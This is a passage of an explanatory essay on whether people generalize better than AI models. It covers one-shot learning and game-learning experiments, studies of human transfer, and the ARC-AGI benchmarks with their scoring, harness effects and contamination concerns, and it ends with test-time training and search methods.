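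Researchers who want to know which rule a model learned therefore have to change the conditions. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction, summarizes the usual stress tests: looking at subgroups separately, using data from another distribution, and altering one part of an input to check whether the answer changes as it should. The screening step in *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, needs no new data. It picks out training examples that contain a suspected cue but have a correct label that contradicts it. If the classifier gives these examples the label associated with the cue unusually often, it is probably relying on the cue. If the training data contains no such examples, researchers have to create them.

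## How far does human learning transfer, and how much of it rests on prior knowledge?

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing how well people apply what they learn to new problems, and their results are more mixed than Sutskever's remark suggests. People can learn a new symbol from one example and a new game in a few minutes. But they regularly fail to use something they have just learned on a problem that looks different.

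### Learning a character from one example

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) tested one-shot learning, which means learning a category from a single example. They collected drawings of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In each trial, a person saw one unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would give an error rate of 95%. People had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.5% for a convolutional network already trained on 30 other alphabets and 8.0% for a network optimized for this kind of task.

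The researchers also wrote a program, Bayesian Program Learning, that had an error rate of only 3.3%. It treats a character as the result of a sequence of pen strokes. Given one image, it infers which sequences could have produced it, then picks the one of the 20 candidates that those strokes fit best. The program learned from the 30 alphabets which strokes are common and how much handwriting varies, but the researchers built in the idea that strokes produce characters.

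Many people know only one or two alphabets, so Lake and colleagues repeated the test after training their program and a convolutional network on only five. The program's error rate rose to about 4%, while the network's rose to between 22% and 24%. The program depended much less on experience than the network did because it had a well-suited prior.

Most later research used an easier test, according to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021). The easier test mixes characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, so high scores on it don't show that a network has matched people on the original test.

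The adults in the experiment already had years of practice at reading and drawing. People also invented these alphabets for other people to read, which may make the characters unusually easy for humans to recognize. Both facts may weaken the support that the result appears to give Sutskever's view that people simply learn better, even though writing is another recent skill.

### Learning a game in minutes

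Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, recruited 300 people to play 90 simple video games. All the objects were plain blocks in randomly assigned colours, so nothing looked like a key or a monster. The levels of a game shared the same rules but had different layouts, so a player who memorized a sequence of moves would get stuck at the next level. People typically learned a game and could handle new levels after a few minutes, or several hundred moves.

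The researchers then built an agent called EMPA with some of the assumptions that people seem to bring to a game. It assumes that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, that things happen when objects touch, that some objects chase or avoid others, and that a player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. It still has to learn which objects do what, and with ten kinds of object there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games.

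EMPA looks for the description that best explains what it has seen so far. It deliberately brings together kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, and it plans its moves by simulating the game under its current best description. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{moves taken}}.$$

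In one game, the player must push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 moves, about as fast as the median person. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning system with none of these assumptions, took 250,000 moves to win two levels and never won the others. At 1,000 moves, EMPA's $\kappa$ would be 0.005, about 1,600 times DDQN's 0.0000032.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. But DDQN is a weak baseline. It moved at random for about the first 1,000 moves, and people had usually finished by then. It also needs far more play than a system like EfficientZero V2.

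EMPA also had considerable help. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of having to find them in an image. The game descriptions it considered were written in the same programming language as the games, so its assumptions fitted the games unusually well. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the fit is worse.

The agent's success depended on its exploration strategy as well as its assumptions about objects. With mostly random exploration instead, it failed badly on games that required a long chain of steps, such as picking up a key to open a door.

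### What familiar cues are worth

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how people play a game when their usual assumptions are harder to use. Knoche used this experiment to show how much experience helps. The researchers designed a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked but kept its structure and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

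| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Background textured to resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
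| Textured background, with every platform and ladder also different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All the visual cues about objects masked together | About 20 | 40 | About nine times the original |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players could still see that the blocks stood out from the background and were worth investigating. When decoys hid this, players took another 3.4 minutes. Making every platform and ladder look different added 2.9 minutes to the textured version, because players could no longer assume that things that look alike behave alike. These general assumptions seem to matter more than knowing what a particular object is for. They may also be why people learned the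 plain-block games so quickly in the experiment by Tsividis and colleagues.

With all these cues masked, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes is probably too low, since the people who quit would presumably have taken longer.

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game to test an agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations even when they bring no reward. The agent needed about 4 million actions to finish, and changing all the textures made little difference. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal textures and 6,500 with the new ones. The agent also did about as well when the researchers masked the meaning of objects, hid them among decoys or obscured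 which surfaces it could stand on. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this slowdown to the prior built into the agent's convolutional network.

People still had a large advantage in the hardest version. They made about 3,000 actions a minute in the smaller game. At that rate, 20 minutes comes to about 60,000 actions, less than a sixtieth of what the agent needed for an easier game. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the people who gave up and the agent's unsuccessful runs.

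People playing the masked game could still use much of what they already knew, such as that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left, that games have goals, and that moving up or to the right usually means progress. When the researchers turned the original game on its side or reversed the keys, the average time rose to nearly 3 minutes in each case. The researchers also made a version that combined the masked cues with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

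Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Where human transfer fails

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, found early evidence that human learning can be surprisingly narrow. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and were tested on other words before and after. In another, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and improved less at judging other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one skill rarely improves another as much, however similar the two are, and that improvement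 probably spreads only through elements the two skills share.

People can also fail to notice that two problems share a solution when the surface details differ. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives, so the general sends small groups along different roads to reach the fortress at the same time. The participants then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The doctor can use the general's solution by aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

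When Gick and Holyoak told people to use the story, most managed it. Davies (2003), summarizing the experiments, puts the rate at 76% for the closest version of the story. Without the hint, typically only about 30% succeeded. Most people therefore understood the solution well enough to apply it but didn't notice that it was relevant. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that people did significantly better with a hint.

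Far transfer occurs when learning in one field improves performance in another that is only loosely related. *Does Far Transfer Exist* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined many experiments on whether chess, music or working-memory training improves children's general abilities and schoolwork. Chess appeared to raise scores by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average child to about the 63rd percentile, compared with 0.16 for music and 0.12 for memory training.

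Most of these gains disappeared in better experiments. When the comparison group also did an engaging activity, to rule out the effects of novelty and high expectations, the gain was 0.03 standard deviations for music and 0.05 for memory training. Only one chess study had such a group, and it found a gain of 0.10. Memory training did improve other memory tasks, by about 0.45.

*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reports a larger analysis of 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. The average far transfer was 0.12 before corrections, and 0.00 when the researchers counted only studies with active comparison groups and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *Training Willpower* is slightly more favourable, since 4 of the 16 meta-analyses it lists reported significant far transfer. But it counts transfer between some fairly similar tasks as far, such as from memory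 training to a self-control test that involves naming colours.

These studies tested whether practice in one activity improves people's thinking in general, so they don't rule out useful transfer between related skills. People who can drive one car can usually drive another, for example. But the results suggest that a model's need for new expert data in each skill is weak evidence of a human advantage, since people also need separate training in chess and mathematics.

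Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review another kind of failure, in which people apply rules that are too simple. In one experiment, people and rats learned to sort patterns into two categories, using a single feature in one task and a combination of two in the other. Both species eventually learned both tasks equally well. On new patterns, the rats did about as well as before on both tasks, but people did much worse on the two-feature task. In a similar experiment, about a third of people used a simple rule that clearly didn't fit. People also tend to treat curved relationships as straight lines, and they find it hard to stop attending to a feature that used to matter.

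In their review, Thalmann and Schulz suggest that people generalize well when a task suits the representations they already have. Infants as young as seven months can recognize a pattern such as ABA in syllables they haven't heard before, and adults can add two numerical patterns together correctly on the first attempt after learning each one separately. Thalmann and Schulz also suggest that transfer between tasks depends mainly on whether both tasks can use the same representations.

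### A better method, or better priors?

One interpretation is that people have a better learning method, so they would learn more than a machine from the same experience even if both started with the same knowledge. The other is that their method is ordinary but their priors suit the world they live in. These explanations are hard to separate because a learning method also includes how a learner chooses what to look at.

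In the earlier example of stars and moons, a learner that needed about 100 pictures to reject the shortcut would need only about five if it could ask for the informative ones. EMPA does something similar when it brings untested objects together. This testing is part of its method, but it can pick useful tests only because it starts with the assumption that contact between objects matters.

The character-learning program and EMPA are good evidence that the human advantage rests on prior knowledge. Both reached roughly human performance after their designers built in suitable knowledge. Neither is a standard neural network, though, so their success doesn't show that deep learning would do as well with the same knowledge. A fairer test would be to give the same prior knowledge to several learning methods, including a neural network, and compare how fast they improve.

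Researchers can also test people on tasks where their priors don't help or are wrong. If priors explain the whole human advantage, it should disappear when they don't help, and people should do worse than machines when they are wrong. If people have a better learning method, they should keep some advantage in both cases. The masked game removed much of the human advantage but not all of it, and the rest could come from a better method or from priors that people still had. The princess game and the experiment with rats fit the priors explanation better, although each is only one task.

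Changing the goal would be another useful test. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures, but does not show experimentally, that a competent player of the Atari game Frostbite could pursue a completely different goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, with little or no further practice. An agent that had learned only which moves raise the score, and not how the game works, would have to start again. If people could switch goals this easily even in games that violated their usual assumptions, it would be strong evidence that they learn in a better way.

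Even if priors explain most of the human advantage, the question remains of where people got them. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have a basic notion of objects by about two months and begin to group things by similarity a month or more later. If evolution supplied most of this knowledge, the way people learn may be quite ordinary. But if children work it out from a few months of observation, they are extremely good at acquiring priors, which would itself be a better learning method. Tsividis and colleagues leave the question open.

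The human advantage is real whether it comes from prior knowledge or from a better way of learning. Someone who guesses correctly that an unfamiliar ladder is for climbing will do better than a machine that has to find out. But the source of the advantage affects how long it will last, because developers could supply missing priors through design or pretraining without finding a new way to learn. It also affects where people will do better, since good priors help only in settings that resemble the world they came from.

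## Do novel abstract puzzles still separate people from machines?

If people owe much of their advantage to prior knowledge, the advantage should shrink on problems that need very little of that knowledge. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to need only what most children know by the age of four. In March 2026, people did far better than any AI model on the newest ARC-AGI test. By September, a model was completing almost every level in fewer moves than the typical person who had completed that level.

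### From grids to games

A puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second. Here is a small made-up example with two pairs, where 0 is an empty cell and the other digits stand for colours:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&1\\2&2&0&0\\2&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\2&2&0&0\\2&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&0&3&3\\2&0&3&3\\2&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&3&3\\0&0&3&3\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

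The solver has to complete this pair:

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\;?$$

The intended rule is to keep the larger object and erase the other, so only the block of 1s should remain. But keeping the object with the higher digit also fits both examples, and a solver using that rule would keep the 4 and get the puzzle wrong. Someone looking at colours would be unlikely to think of this second rule, but a model that receives the grids as digits might.

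Chollet wanted to isolate the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples, so every puzzle has a different rule and memorizing old solutions doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out what a symbol stands for. People need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper introducing the third test.

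ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. In cd82, for instance, the player has to copy a picture in the top left corner, using one action that rotates a container and another that applies paint. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize wanted to test four abilities together: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

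The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable things such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Such familiar cues helped people a great deal in the experiments by Dubey and colleagues. The designers also checked that the games were different enough from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

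### The human baseline

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 untrained people. Between two and ten of them tried each puzzle, and each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play games in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

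ARC Prize therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person can't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. The selection also favours people, because ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that too few people could finish.

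The score for a model depends on its action efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the model takes $a$, it earns

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2.$$

A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. In practice, a model that needs more than five times the baseline scores nothing, because ARC Prize stops it at that point to save money. The cap of 1.15 limits how much a clever trick on one level can raise the average.

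Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1+2+3+(4\times 0.25)}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{7}{15},$$

or 47%, although it completed four of the five levels.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best person's result on each level as the baseline. One lucky early choice could make that result very hard to match, so ARC Prize switched to the median person's result and raised the cap from 1 to 1.15. The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

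The median covers only people who completed the level, so a model has to play about as efficiently as they did to score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

### How quickly the scores rose

OpenAI's language models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Specialized systems did better, with the best score rising from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition (ARC Prize, 2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

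ARC Prize tests companies' models on semi-private puzzles and games. These pass through the companies' servers, so they could leak. It keeps the fully private ones for competitions, where entries run offline on limited hardware. The table also lists the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. Many of the 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and those for December come from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) article on the foundation's latest competition.

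| Test | Set | Date | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | Dec 2024 | o3 | Not listed | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not listed | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Private | Nov 2025 | NVARC (competition winner) | Its own, offline | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Not listed | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Private | Dec 2026 | Fields Model (competition winner) | Its own, offline | 91.3% |
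| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's adapter | 100% |
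| ARC-AGI-3 | Private | Dec 2026 | Tufa Labs (competition winner) | Its own, offline | 72.6% |

### Why the first models failed at the games

ARC Prize examined 160 replays of early attempts at ARC-AGI-3 by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models usually noticed what an action did but couldn't use this to work out how the game worked. In one game, cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move that one action rotated the container and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two to copy the picture.

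The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout and wasted moves testing that idea. People made a similar mistake in the princess game.

Sometimes a model completed a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

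Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to any. ARC Prize had to use a special test mode to get GPT-5.5 to explain its thinking, so its explanations come from a different run than its official score.

OpenAI found another possible cause when it investigated the low score of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also started deleting the oldest part.

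OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long record instead of deleting part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Some of the failures ARC Prize found in the older models may therefore have been caused by poor memory. A player who forgets why a plan worked is likely to apply the wrong lesson in the next level. But OpenAI made the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and even with better memory, that model scored below the 48% estimated for the average tester.

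### Which harness makes the comparison fair?

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, where it has to choose what to write down and carry forward. Its best score was 99.9% with the provider adapter, which uses OpenAI's system for retaining hidden reasoning and compacting long records. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

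TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, uses scores from different harnesses. With the standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

The choice of harness can change which model comes first. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. But *Results* reports 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

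ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their plans between moves and didn't have to rely only on notes. Retaining reasoning and summarizing long records are also general features that help with many tasks.

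A harness designed for particular games is much less informative. In ARC Prize's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% both ways. Much of the knowledge behind the 97.1% score presumably came from the people who built the harness. The same problem can arise with grid puzzles. Software from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly checks and revises a model's answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. Chollet and colleagues say the harnesses of this type that they had seen were specific to one domain.

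Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort with the adapter. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

With the standard harness, Astra was probably already ahead of the average human tester. It scored 62.7% on the harder semi-private games, while OpenAI estimated that people scored 48% on the easier public ones. The size of the lead is unclear because the games differ.

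### Had the models practised on similar puzzles?

Even if the test puzzles are private, a model can be trained on many puzzles of the same kind, which makes a high score weaker evidence of generalization.

When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or its colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those digits, so it had evidently seen enough ARC puzzles in training to recognize the format. Chollet said in December 2024 that o3 had also trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

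*ARC-AGI-3* explains that developers could take this much further by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles would resemble at least one the model had practised on. The model would still have to recognize which rule applied, but it would seldom have to discover a new kind of rule from a few examples.

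Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge-dependent overfitting. They think it has happened with both grid tests, but they can't say whether developers did it deliberately or how much it raised the scores. So the score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is weaker evidence of generalization than the same score from a person who had never seen such a puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues also argue more broadly that a model reasons well only in domains it already knows a lot about, while human reasoning isn't limited in this way. The claim about models may well have been true in January 2026, but the claim about humans seems too strong, given how badly people played Dubey and colleagues' masked game.

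Overfitting is harder with ARC-AGI-3. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private games share few mechanics with them. Still, GPT-6 Astra was released more than five months after the test launched. AI companies could have trained models on similar games in that time, and outsiders can't check whether they did.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry based on an openly available language model. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics processor for nine hours. The system learned each game by testing guesses about the rules and keeping notes on the results, without training on the test games. However, one of the entries that Frieder selected for the final ranking included weights trained by reinforcement learning, so this isn't a clean test of a model without relevant practice.

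### Does a right answer mean that the model found the right rule?

A solver can also get a puzzle right with the wrong rule, as the network did with the stars and moons. For example, if the two colours in the last grid of the made-up puzzle were swapped, both rules would give the same answer.

Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such cases in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of fairly simple puzzles in the ARC format that test basic concepts, such as inside and outside or top and bottom. Models including o3 had to give the answer and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule expressed the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way or was simply wrong. They compared the results with rules that people had written for the same puzzles.

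When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy. But their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's rules did, and captured the intended concept less often. When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy dropped sharply, although many of their rules were still correct. They had often understood the puzzle but couldn't carry out the solution. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' ability to abstract from text and understate their ability to abstract from pictures.

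Asking for the rule isn't a perfect test either, because a model may state a rule it didn't use, and so may a person trying to explain a quick intuition. The models in the study were also about a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result may not hold for current models.

The games make it harder to succeed with a wrong rule, because later levels build on earlier ones. Opus's theory about teleporting was good enough for the first level of ka59 but useless on the second. A model that completes nearly every level of nearly every game has probably learned most of the mechanics correctly.

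Astra's notes support the same conclusion. For each game, it invented a compact code that recorded where things were, how they affected each other and which actions to take in what order. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, for example, it listed their lengths and wrote a plan to extend one, retract another and then shorten the first. These notes are good evidence that it had worked out the rules, whether or not it used the concepts a human player would.

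### What the tests leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not consider the model an AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI.

One reason is that in the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and nothing happens until the player moves, so there is always time to think. A new employee, by contrast, may have to deal with colleagues who change their minds, goals that nobody has properly defined, and mistakes that show up only months later. A model's success at the games is only weak evidence that it could handle such a job.

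The results count heavily against one version of the claim that people generalize better. On small, self-contained problems that need little prior knowledge, people no longer seem better than the best models at discovering an unfamiliar rule, and they no longer need fewer moves to do it. The games require some transfer, but only between levels of the same game. They don't test whether what a model learns in one field helps it in a very different one.

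ARC Prize has responded to each success with a harder test. Making harder tests follows from a standard that Chollet proposed in December 2024, though critics might call it moving the goalposts. By that standard, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and the only way to check is to keep trying to create them.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may be less useful for comparing models with people. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and wants it to measure an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. Many ordinary people can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game on their first attempt, but far fewer have ever invented something important. If most people also fail the new tasks, a model's low score won't show that it lacks an ability most people have.

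## How do test-time training and search let a model handle a task it has never seen?

A model that fails a new puzzle when it answers immediately may succeed if it first uses some computation on that puzzle. Test-time training does this by briefly updating the model's weights on the puzzle's own examples. Inference-time search usually leaves the weights unchanged and has the model generate, test and revise candidate solutions. Both helped raise the ARC-AGI scores, but people disagree about whether they amount to generalization or are a compute-heavy substitute for it.

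### Practising on one puzzle

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried the method on ARC-AGI-1 with Llama 3, a family of openly available language models. They first fine-tuned the models on artificial puzzles of the same kind. For each test puzzle, they then did the following:

1. Hide the answer to one of the examples and have the model work it out from the others. A puzzle with three examples gives three practice puzzles, and more if the remaining examples also appear in different orders.
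2. Make extra copies by rotating, flipping or recolouring all the grids of a practice puzzle in the same way, up to 250 practice items in total.
3. Train on these items twice. Only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, changes, and the next puzzle gets a fresh one.
4. Answer several transformed copies of the real puzzle, then undo the transformation on each answer, for example by rotating it back.
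5. Vote. The three most common answers for each transformation go into a final round, and the two most common there become the model's two attempts.

Besides adding practice, recolouring can rule out shortcuts that fit the original examples. In the made-up puzzle where the solver should keep the larger object, keeping the object with the higher digit also fits both examples. Swapping the digits 1 and 2 everywhere turns the first example into one where a group of 1s stays and a single 2 disappears. The higher-digit rule fails on this copy, but the larger-object rule still works. This method works only because a person already knew that the choice of colours is arbitrary.

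The researchers measured what each step added by removing it. They used a model with 1 billion parameters and 80 puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---:|
| Fine-tuned model without test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without rotated, flipped and recoloured copies | 13 |
| Training on each example separately, with no others as context | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
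| Training only on the hidden answer, not on the other examples' answers too | 26 |

Without the transformed copies, two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. Pooling the answers from all the transformations by vote worked much better than using any one transformation, and the two-round vote nearly always picked the right answer if it was among the candidates.

A model with 8 billion parameters went from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation puzzles. Combining the method with another team's model and program-writing system raised the score to 61.9%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. But the combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles, possibly because they differ more from the training data. *arc tiny transformer models*, a collection of small networks, reports a similar jump from 9% to 47.75% for a network with 50 million parameters, using 128 transformed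 copies for the vote.

The method also works outside grids, but the gains are smaller. Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, with ten worked examples for each task. Text can't be rotated like a grid, so the model practised only on reshuffled examples. Average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. Matching brackets was among the tasks that improved most, but accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The researchers suspect that this practice helps a model pick up a pattern but does little for step-by-step calculation.

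### Generating candidates and checking them

The simplest form of search is to have a model write out many separate chains of reasoning. If each has a probability $p$ of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of $n$ chains does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $n = 100$, the chance that at least one sample is correct is about 87%. But the solver still has to recognize the right answer. If one wrong answer turns up 5% of the time, it will usually win a vote, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

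ARC puzzles include examples that a model can use to test candidate solutions, which is more reliable than a vote. The model can write a program that turns one grid into another, run it on the examples and discard it if it gets any of them wrong. Chollet and colleagues use the term "refinement loop" for a system that repeats this, using the errors to guide the next candidates. A system in one 2025 contest paper evolved Python programs this way and built up a library of reusable parts. A system in another evolved instructions in plain English.

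Commercial reasoning models do something similar within a single long chain of thought, trying an idea, detecting an error and going back. The amount of checking varies widely. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think both solved one easy puzzle, but Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000.

A program can pass the test and still be wrong, like the one that keeps the higher digit. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs without a neural network. It solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, the system found more programs that fitted all the examples when it had more time to search, but it didn't solve any more puzzles.

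Suppose that for every correct program, ten wrong ones also fit the examples. Searching ten times longer finds about ten times as many of each, so the odds of picking a correct one don't improve. The solver needs some other reason to prefer one program, such as that it is shorter or uses more natural concepts. That preference is a prior, so even a very fast search depends on having a good one.

### Writing a working model of a game

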